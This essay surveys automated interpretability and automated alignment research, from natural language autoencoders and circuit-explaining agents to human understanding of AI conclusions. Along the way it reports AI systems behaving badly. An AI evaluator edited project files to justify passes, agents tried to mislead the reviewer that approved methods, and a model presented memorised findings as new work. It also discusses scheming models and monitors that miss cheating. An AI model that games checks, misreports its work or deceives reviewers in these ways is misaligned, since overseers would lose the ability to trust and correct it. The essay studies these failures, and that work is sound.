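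Even a correct answer may reveal little about the network. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text alone. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as each person's favourite food, and then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, up from about 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. Oracles can therefore recover some knowledge that isn't in the text, but they miss most of it, since the models that had learned these facts answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly themselves.

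In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced explanations with a built-in check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target network. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the English and has to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for getting closer to the original. The score compares their error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

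score = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. The team's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers also tested whether an explanation was connected to what the network did next. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, replacing "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then reconstructed an activation from each version of the explanation and added the difference to Claude's activation. This worked about half the time, and when it did, Claude usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". This is evidence about the mechanism, because changing what the explanation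 described changed the outcome in the expected way.

The same explanation contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Readers can catch a made-up detail like this by checking the prompt, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, warns that made-up claims about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and seek other evidence before they fully trust a finding.

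In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, AI-written explanations indicated 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary conversations. Nobody can check directly what Claude believed, but this difference between tests and ordinary conversations is what one would expect if the explanations reflected something real. In another exercise, an auditor found a model's hidden motivation 12–15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them.

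An explanation can be false and still produce a good reconstruction. Suppose the verbaliser writes "white jacket" whenever a text is informal, and the reconstructor learns to interpret the phrase as a marker of informality. The reconstruction score rises, but a human reader would wrongly think the text involves a white jacket. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that explanations could pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back was working, rather than that the descriptions were good.

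Bills and colleagues worried about private codes in 2023, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) now gives an example of training producing them. In an artificial setting where the experimenters knew exactly what was true, verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A high reconstruction score therefore can't rule out such codes in Anthropic's explanations, though this result doesn't mean those explanations are full of them.

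### When an AI agrees with the experts

Human experts have already explained some circuits, so researchers can also check whether an AI interpreter reaches the same conclusions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does this for six circuit-analysis tasks from earlier papers. Nearly all the parts in these circuits are attention heads, which move information between tokens. The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

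Their AI interpreter, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the circuit's parts and had to work out what each one does. It could see which tokens a head attends to and which words the network ranks as most likely at each layer. It could also replace a part's output with that part's output on a different sentence and see what changed. It wrote new sentences to test its guesses, and averaged 14.2 tool calls per part. Claude then grouped parts that seemed to do the same job. GPT-5, as the judge, matched each explanation to one of the experts' descriptions.

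By this measure, the system looked competitive with the experts. But so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and explained each part in one go. The score was based only on the systems' conclusions, so it didn't measure how differently they had investigated. The judge's task was also multiple choice, and the experts had divided one circuit into only two groups, so matching explanations at random would be right half the time.

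The researchers looked into the disagreements and found that the experts weren't always right. An earlier paper had described one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. But in 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An AI interpreter that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

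Some of the agreement may also have come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the Mary and John circuit, it listed the heads by number and described what they do without running any experiments. It had apparently learned the published findings in training. Claude never said during its investigation that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for new discoveries. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude guessed an algorithm similar to the published one, again without experiments.

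To test how much Claude was relying on memory, the team mixed the experimental results with shuffled versions of the same numbers. If Claude were only reciting the paper, this noise shouldn't affect its accuracy. Accuracy changed little until about 70% of the mixture was noise, then fell substantially, so memory can't explain all of Claude's accuracy. It may still explain some of it at lower noise levels, where Claude could have been remembering the answer or seeing the real pattern through the noise.

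Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no experts. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. The researchers swapped the weights of each pair of heads in a circuit and treated the size of the change as the distance between them. In a good grouping, heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

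silhouette score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here *a* is the head's average distance from the rest of its own group, and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

For the Mary and John circuit, random groups averaged −0.28, the AI interpreter's groups 0.03 and the experts' groups 0.21. For the larger circuit, which has 64 heads and tracks objects in boxes, the averages were −0.24, −0.13 and 0.17. On the larger circuit, at least, the AI interpreter's account was much worse than the experts', since its groups scored closer to random groups than to the experts' groups.

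The swap test intervenes on the network, so it gives evidence about the mechanism, whereas comparison with published papers shows only agreement with experts. But the test checks only which heads belong together, so an AI interpreter that grouped the right heads but described their job wrongly would get the same score.

### Rerunning the research

An explanation can also fail because the experiments behind it don't support it, and someone who reads only the final report may never find out. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI evaluator that runs the code behind interpretability research, and tests it on 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of the projects, 10 repeating published work and 10 tackling open questions, and people wrote the other 10.

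The evaluator uses yes-or-no checklists to judge whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the code runs and gives the same numbers again, and whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. The team ran it three times on each project and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time. Three human experts, who also co-wrote the paper, used the same checklists, with one expert per project.

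The AI evaluator agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time in each area. Average agreement fell to about 45% for versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. These weaker versions failed too many items, so reading a report carefully is a poor substitute for running the code.

When most items pass, an evaluator can have a high agreement rate without catching any problems. In this study, consistency checks failed 27.3% of the time on average. If the experts failed them at a similar rate, an evaluator that passed everything would agree with them about 73% of the time. The specific problems each found are more informative. The experts found 87 problems, and the AI evaluator found 67 of those and 51 more. If all 138 were genuine, the experts found 63% of them and the AI evaluator found 86%. The experts rated the evaluator's work above 4.7 out of 5, but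 they were grading their own team's system.

Some of the problems were serious. One AI agent studied the Mary and John circuit and concluded that its results strongly supported its hypothesis. Yet in its own test, the circuit kept −4.2% of the full network's preference for the right name, meaning it slightly favored the wrong one on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that conclusions like this came from the agent's memory of published work. If so, comparing the report with that work might have given it a good score. In another project, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts of the network.

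The human experts caught problems that the AI evaluator missed. One noticed that a report had supported a claim about several multilingual tasks with a figure of +0.13 that came from translation alone. In early runs, the AI evaluator also sometimes changed a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and the team had to restrict its access.

Running the code shows whether an explanation meets two basic requirements, that the reported results are real and that the conclusions follow from them. It can't show that the explanation describes the mechanism, because a badly chosen experiment may give the same misleading result every time. The items about new models and new data come closer to testing prediction. Some of these checks were shallow, such as testing only whether the early layers of another model do a similar job, and the human experts didn't think that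 was enough.

### Circuits with a known answer

To check whether an explanation describes the real mechanism, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One of them reads a list of letters and calculates, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the list c, x, a, its outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One part of the network detects each x and another combines the results. Researchers can read the correct role of each of the benchmark's 163 parts from the programs. The variety of tasks makes it less likely that an AI interpreter can answer from memory.

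The team's system, HyVE, studies one part at a time. It examines the part's activity, proposes what the part does, and designs and runs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE makes another, up to three in total. It then gives each part one of five labels, such as "aggregator", and a short description of its role, and explains what the whole circuit does. Two AI judges scored the descriptions from 0 to 1, and the team kept the lower score. The table shows the results with four models running HyVE.

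| Model | Correct labels | Description score | Whole task correct | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because the correct label for 72 of the 163 parts is "mapper". A system that gave every part that label would score 44%. Writing descriptions is a harder test, and even the best model scored only 0.59 on it.

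Gemini did much better at describing what the whole circuit does. That is easier because HyVE also receives examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs. Someone who sees c, x, a turn into 0, 1/2 and 1/3 may work out the task without knowing anything about the network's parts, which is how Nadia knew her circuit.

The team also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model but no prescribed method. It identified the whole task exactly as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Scoring only the task descriptions would not have shown that Claude Code often didn't test its claims, while HyVE did.

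HyVE's proposals usually made sense. When people scored a sample of them, the three strongest models averaged 1.94 out of 2 for how well their proposals followed from their observations. Testing the proposals was harder. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were more likely to be indirect or incomplete. In one case, HyVE proposed that part of a network detected spam by combining information from earlier words, but the test it planned didn't check whether that information was combined.

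Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors. An incomplete test is more worrying, because the code runs and the result seems to support the whole explanation.

The networks in the benchmark are smaller and tidier than most networks produced by ordinary training, so the team also tried HyVE on ten parts of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. With Claude, HyVE described eight parts correctly and two partly correctly. With GPT-5.4, it described six correctly and three partly correctly. Gemini had produced the best descriptions on the artificial networks, but here it described only one part correctly, two partly correctly and seven incorrectly. It often described a part as helping to produce the answer when the part's activity was only related to the answer.

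No known program exists for this circuit, so the researchers had to write the correct answers themselves. A good score therefore again measures agreement with experts, although these experts based their answers on interventions. The results on this circuit and on the artificial networks are the best evidence in these studies that AI interpreters can sometimes describe a real mechanism. The large change in Gemini's results also shows that success on artificial networks doesn't guarantee success on ordinary ones.

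Khan and colleagues recommend using such agents to assist human researchers, who should be able to see failed and incomplete experiments along with the explanation. They distinguish their work from Singh and colleagues' *Agentic-imodels* (2026), in which AI agents design interpretable models of tabular data. Singh and colleagues call the results "agentic interpretability tools" in their subtitle, which suggests that the intended readers include AI agents. A model could score well on a test of whether an AI agent can interpret it and still be unreadable to a person.

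## What is lost when people accept an AI's conclusion?

As AI interpreters improve, their explanations will pass more of these tests, and people will have less reason to read them. Someone who believes a conclusion because an AI interpreter reports it, and who couldn't reconstruct or check the grounds for it, accepts it on authority. People would do this routinely under full automation, where AI systems find, test and judge explanations and people receive only the result. How much they would lose depends on what the explanations gave them besides the conclusion.

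### Olah's reservations

Chris Olah made an early case for caution in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), responding to the neuron explanations that OpenAI had published earlier the same month. He called them an interesting proof of concept. AI seemed to be improving exponentially, and he thought using AI might be interpretability's best chance of keeping up. But he wanted a version of interpretability that relied purely on human analysis, if at all possible.

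His reluctance was partly aesthetic, which is why he compared automated interpretability with the four colour theorem, whose computer proof many people find unattractive. He also believes that neural networks are full of beautiful structure that would be worth studying even if safety were less pressing. A certificate is of little use to someone who wants to see that structure, but that loss gives other people no reason to do without automation.

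Olah was more concerned about trust. If people rely on AI to audit the safety of AI systems, they need some reason to trust the auditor. An AI interpreter might misreport what it found, and a person who received only its conclusion would have no way to tell. Olah expected researchers to find clever ways around this problem, but he worried that many of these workarounds would make interpretability more likely to fail at the same time as other safety methods.

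He doesn't give an example, but suppose a company tests several models for dishonesty by questioning them, then chooses its AI interpreter from those that pass. If the questions miss some kind of dishonesty, the interpreter may be dishonest in that way and may not report it in the models it examines. The company wanted interpretability to catch what its questions missed, but interpretability would then fail for the same reason the questions did.

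Olah accepted that human analysis might not be enough and that interpretability might have to rely on automation. He also suggested a middle way, "AI-assisted interpretability", in which AI speeds up the research and people still verify the important parts. To decide which parts are important, we have to know what people lose when they don't verify them.

### Questions nobody put to the AI

Suppose a shop asks an AI interpreter whether its customer-service model will reveal customers' addresses. The interpreter finds that the model recognises an address by a house number next to a street name and leaves both out of its replies, so it correctly reports that addresses are safe. A month later, the shop connects the model to a delivery tracker that gives locations as map coordinates. Anyone who knows how the model recognises addresses can see that it might reveal the coordinates, but the shop's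 manager, who read only the conclusion, still believes that addresses are safe.

Advocates of automation answer that people can simply ask the AI again. An AI interpreter could examine the model with the tracker attached in a few minutes, and its answer would probably be better than the guess of a person who had studied the old explanation. If the AI is always available, people gain little from knowing the explanation themselves.

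This works as long as somebody realises there is something new to ask. The manager has no reason to think so, because the question of addresses seems settled.

People are also poor at noticing what they don't understand. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) reviews experiments on this. In one, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. In others, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated what they knew. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth because it is particularly strong for explanations. A scientist whose AI model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may come to believe that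 they understand the phenomenon.

These experiments didn't involve AI interpreters, and Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that such illusions aren't unique to AI. But the experiments do give us a reason to doubt that people will know when to ask again.

How much this matters depends on what people will do with the conclusion. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) distinguishes two cases in physics. Once physicists have validated an algorithm that sorts particle collisions, they don't need to understand its individual decisions, because the analysis uses only its overall rates of success and error. But if an AI system reports an anomaly with only a measure of how unlikely it is, physicists can't tell whether they have found new physics or a faulty detector, or what to measure next.

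An AI interpreter that picks out a few suspicious features from a million is like the sorting algorithm, and people may need only its error rates. But if it reports that a model is hiding something, people need to know what that is before they can decide what to do.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

Sometimes researchers ask the wrong question. In Olah's example, image-recognition networks reliably develop a detector for dogs' heads, and the layer just before it has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Suppose a researcher tests whether that earlier layer detects dogs' heads by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the layer's activations. The probe will be very accurate, because snouts, fur and eyes together nearly always mean a dog's head. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the layer contains a dog-head detector.

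The probe showed that one can predict dogs' heads from the layer, but the researcher wanted to know what the layer represents. Someone who looked through the layer would find the snouts and notice the mistake, but would have no reason to suspect it from the probe's accuracy alone. Olah concludes that researchers should start with a network's small parts, because anyone who starts with a plausible hypothesis can easily find misleading evidence for it.

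An AI interpreter could notice this mistake too. It can look through every neuron in the layer, which people rarely have time to do, and point out that the question doesn't fit what it found. In Olah's example, automation might well do better than people.

An AI interpreter's task is harder when the question doesn't match what people want. The shop asked about addresses, but its customers care whether strangers can find out where they live. An AI interpreter has to know why the shop asked the question to see that it is too narrow. ARC's formal claims raised the same difficulty. The shop could explain its purpose more fully, but people often work out what they care about only when they see the details.

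Tools also influence which questions people ask. When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put online. Messeri and Crockett expect AI tools to narrow research in a similar way. They warn of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every hypothesis they could test but are exploring only the ones that suit AI tools. In physics, for example, Grosso and colleagues point out that an AI model that strictly enforces a known symmetry of nature can't discover physics that breaks the symmetry.

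Automated labelling has already had this kind of problem. Many pipelines describe the texts that activate a neuron because those descriptions are easy to score. One such description missed that the neuron makes a Llama model more likely to output "John". People designed these pipelines, so the problem can't be blamed entirely on the AI.

### Errors that happen together

Several reviewers are much better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous models will get past all three. Now suppose a shared blind spot hides 5% of dangerous models from all of them. Each reviewer can still miss 10% overall, so their individual records look the same. But about 5% of dangerous models now get past all three, fifty times as many as before.

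Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents doing research are likely to have more blind spots in common than human researchers, because they share weights, training methods and data. They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that a new model isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is strong. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail together. The overall assessment can then be far too confident even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

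They also expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to spot. An AI system trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those that people miss. Some may be mistakes nobody would think to look for. For example, an AI agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

The usual reply is that track records and independent replication can justify trust. Researchers could have AI interpreters from different companies, or small models trained only for this work, repeat one another's analyses. People share blind spots too. Bowkis and colleagues mention that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it.

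Researchers could also measure how often the AI interpreters fail together by hiding a problem in each of 200 models. Three independent reviewers would probably never all miss the same problem, but the three with the common blind spot would all miss about ten. Anthropic has already run a simpler exercise, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. One team deliberately introduced a problem into a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

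This answer works well for problems like those researchers know how to plant, but less well for new ones, since a new ability can suddenly create a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would be wrong at once. Replication also takes time. Physicists could safely keep believing in the aether until experiments and relativity changed their minds, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

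An AI interpreter's good track record is therefore enough reason to accept its account of what a neuron detects, since someone else can repeat the test and a mistake does little harm. The same record is much weaker support for a claim that a model is safe.

A person who reads an AI's persuasive explanation and agrees with it may adopt the AI's mistake, so adding people to the process doesn't automatically make errors more independent. For that, people have to do some of the thinking themselves, and it helps if they don't all think alike. Messeri and Crockett cite research in which cognitively diverse teams were better at solving problems, especially complex ones. They worry that scientists will see AI tools as neutral and stop looking for other points of view, although the tools reflect their training data and their developers' outlook.

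### Someone who can give reasons

People are entitled to an explanation of some decisions. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law can require lenders to explain their decisions, which prevents them from using opaque models. An applicant who hears only that a model gave them a low score can't point out an error or work out what to change. Amodei also makes a broader claim about the powerful AI systems he expects, that it would be "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". This rules out only total ignorance, which is a much weaker requirement than having people follow every explanation.

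People already depend on experts whose reasons they can't check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) says he believes many things without having the evidence himself, and argues that scientists do the same. He describes a physics experiment that no single person could have carried out. The published paper had 99 authors, and many authors of such a paper won't know where a given number in it came from. If knowing a result required having all the evidence for it, none of the 99 would know what their own paper had found. Hardwig thinks that either people can know things without having the evidence or only the group knows them. He also thinks it is sometimes more rational to defer to others than to think for oneself.

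An advocate of automation can say that a person who relies on an AI interpreter is in the same position as one of those physicists. Almassi offers some further support in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. He agrees that experts depend on one another but rejects what he calls the "no-evidence thesis", roughly the idea that a person who trusts an expert has no evidence for what the expert says. If a human expert's word can be evidence, the word of an AI interpreter with a good record probably can be too. Shevchenko (2024), however, warns in *On epistemic dependence* that accepting this dependence uncritically may open a gap between knowledge and understanding.

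Hardwig's argument shows that a person can reasonably accept an AI's conclusion, but it doesn't supply a person who has the reasons for it. For every number in the physics paper, some physicist could presumably explain how they got it, answer objections, and lose their reputation if they had made it up. Under full automation, no person can do this. The AI interpreter can give reasons when asked, and they may be excellent, but if no person can follow them, anyone who objects can only cite another AI's opinion in response.

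It is easier to keep someone responsible for a decision than to keep someone who can explain it. An airline is responsible for its planes even though its directors couldn't explain how an engine works, and the law could treat companies that release AI models the same way. But the airline also employs engineers who can find out what went wrong and explain it to a court. Bowkis and colleagues describe a later stage of automation in which people evaluate AI-generated research much as a funding body evaluates the results of a grant. Someone in that role could sign a safety assessment and take the blame if it turned out to be wrong, but the only reason they could give for signing it would be that the AI had usually been right.

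### Keeping the skill to check

People generally learn to check work by doing it. Grosso and colleagues argue that even if future physicists do less of the analysis themselves, they will need to understand whole analyses in depth to find AI agents' mistakes. They add that checking an agent's complex analysis can be as hard as writing it. In Bai and colleagues' study, human experts caught some problems that the AI evaluator had missed. Someone who had never run such experiments might have missed them too.

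Messeri and Crockett report that people trust AI more outside their own field, where they are also less able to tell when a result is too good to be true. They think the risks may be low when researchers use AI to write code that they could have written themselves, given enough time. Fewer researchers will be able to write such code themselves if new ones never learn how.

Advocates of automation can reply that human attention is too scarce to spend on keeping in practice. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers", because there are far more exciting directions than people to work on them. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of AI models. In 2025, he expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years but feared that extremely powerful systems could arrive as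 soon as 2026 or 2027. If people insist on understanding everything themselves, they may understand a few parts of a model well while nobody examines the rest.

People have also given up many skills without much harm. Olah notes that programs can be reduced to basic machine instructions, but programmers don't work at that level. They can safely ignore the instructions because the software that produces them follows exact rules, and because some people can still check it. Olah wants mechanistic interpretability to provide a similar foundation that people could use, with effort, to check any higher-level claim, but it would protect no one if everyone lost the skill to use it.

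Scarce attention is a good reason to check fewer of an AI's conclusions, but not to stop checking. Suppose AI interpreters write 1,600 reports and 2% of them contain a serious mistake. At half an hour each, reading them all would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Reading a random 100 would take 50 hours and have about an 87% chance of including at least one bad report. It would also keep the reader in practice at recognising bad reports, and the sample is useful only if they can do that.

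### Testing the outcome

These losses would matter much less if people could directly test for what they care about. If a training method stops a model from deceiving its users, developers might reasonably use it without knowing why it works. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from research on training methods. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth).

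For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then tested the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again. They never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade them to train the model on a stronger model's answers. The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

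gap closed = (score after training − score before training) ÷ (perfect score − score before training)

If a model scores 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed 50% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these percentages, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%. So an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

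According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods also nearly always reduced misbehaviour in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it.

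The agents' lead over human researchers is smaller than it looks from Anthropic's main figures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the humans closed 20%. But the agents' figure is an average over the results of whole runs, one of which included more than 150 attempts. The human figure is an average over the proposals of six people, who had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

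Taking the best of many noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are. If 150 methods all really closed half the gap, and chance typically shifted each score by three percentage points, the highest-scoring one would appear to close about 58%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Still, the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven kinds of misbehaviour for which people submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average.

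A method could win without anyone understanding why it worked. People can therefore find good fixes for a well-measured problem by looking only at results, which is a strong argument for automation. But human understanding played a part. People chose the kinds of misbehaviour, and when the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The agents also drew on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. To counter jailbreaks, they edited the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal, which interpretability researchers had described in 2024.

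The researchers also gave some agents a human idea to start from, which made little difference to the results. They caution that this doesn't show human ideas are useless, since all the agents had read the same literature. They still required every agent to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results, so that people could follow what it had tried and why. A monitor rejected papers that didn't match the code.

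Olah's worry applies to the search for cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and looked for the cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the count would leave out any kind of cheating that Claude tends to overlook. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since Claude's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

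The researchers have since retitled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They also changed a sentence about how they judge whether a fix works, replacing "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" with "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". The new wording is more accurate because fallible people design the benchmarks.

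Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely test whether an advanced AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that others may appear only after days of work, which makes testing for them slow.

They also tried something closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to fix all ten problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%, though these figures cover only the ten problems. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Someone who knew why the examples worked might be able to predict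 this, but anyone else would have to do the training and run the tests again.

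## Can an AI teach people what it has found?

When people accept an AI's conclusion without knowing the reasons for it, this is often because nobody tried to explain them. An AI interpreter could explain its findings until someone understood them well enough to answer new questions without its help. This would keep much of the speed of automation without giving up human understanding. It would work only if AI systems can teach this kind of thing, and people would need to test what they had learned.

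### An explainer that adapts to its reader

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should help users understand it better through conversation. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, the model keeps track over several turns of what the user knows and has misunderstood, adapts its explanations accordingly, and offers help without waiting for a question. An automatic label, by contrast, is the same for every reader. Most interpretability research treats explanations as a means to something else, such as debugging, but Kim and colleagues also value the understanding itself.

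Leo, for example, had heard that the circuit outputs 0 on all-negative lists because its running value starts at 0. Unlike a label, a tutor could ask him what the circuit would output for the list −5, −2 if the running value started at 10. If Leo answered −2, the tutor could infer that he doesn't know what the running value does, and could take him through the list one number at a time until he saw that the answer is 10. A tutor might also have helped the shop manager who thought that customers' addresses were safe. If it knew why the manager cared about addresses, it could have brought up the map coordinates without being asked.

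Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind report no experiments, and their examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program infers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play. It gives one of its own concepts a made-up name and sets puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone.

Proponents of agentic interpretability acknowledge its weaknesses. A conversation covers what happens to come up, so it is an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation and may miss important behaviour. It also relies on the model's cooperation. The proponents accept that agentic interpretability may not be the right tool if a model deceives people deliberately and successfully, and they think methods that inspect the network directly may suit high-stakes safety work better. The tutor's main strength, its information about what the user believes, makes deception a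 bigger problem because the model can also use that information to choose a false story the user is likely to accept.

One proposal for studying deceptive models is "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to the model while switching off or turning up parts of its network, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see. They would learn something important if it contradicted itself, but a consistent story would not prove that it was honest.

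Even an honest model may be bad at teaching people how it works. Kim and colleagues point out that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, just as native speakers often can't state the grammar of their language. A model that explains itself could therefore teach people something false, even if it teaches well. A separate AI interpreter that reads the network's activations might give more accurate explanations, but the activation oracles described earlier named a hidden word correctly only about one time in five.

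It is also hard to measure whether this kind of teaching works. Each user's replies change what the model says next, so no two people get the same explanation, and researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or compare two methods. Kim and colleagues suggest testing users after the conversation instead, by having them predict what the model would do in new cases, for instance which answers it would rate as good. This is close to measuring explanation utility.

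### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn something new from inside a network comes from chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself and plays better than any person. It combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles.

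The researchers assumed that when AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, some concept explained the preference. They represented a concept as a list of weights, most of them zero, on the activations in one layer. At every step, the weighted sum of the activations had to be at least as high for the preferred line as for the rejected one. Suppose a position in the preferred line produces activations of 2, 1 and 4, and the matching position in the rejected line produces 2, 3 and 1. The weights 0, 0 and 1 give sums of 4 and 1, as required. Many other weights would work for a single pair, so the researchers compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves.

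The researchers looked for concepts in positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero had probably learned late in its training whatever decided those positions. To check the method, the researchers tried it on concepts that people had already labelled. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports the results. For concepts about which pieces were on the board, the weights ordered unseen examples correctly 99% of the time, but for concepts from Stockfish, another chess program, they did so only about 76% of the time.

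The researchers then kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

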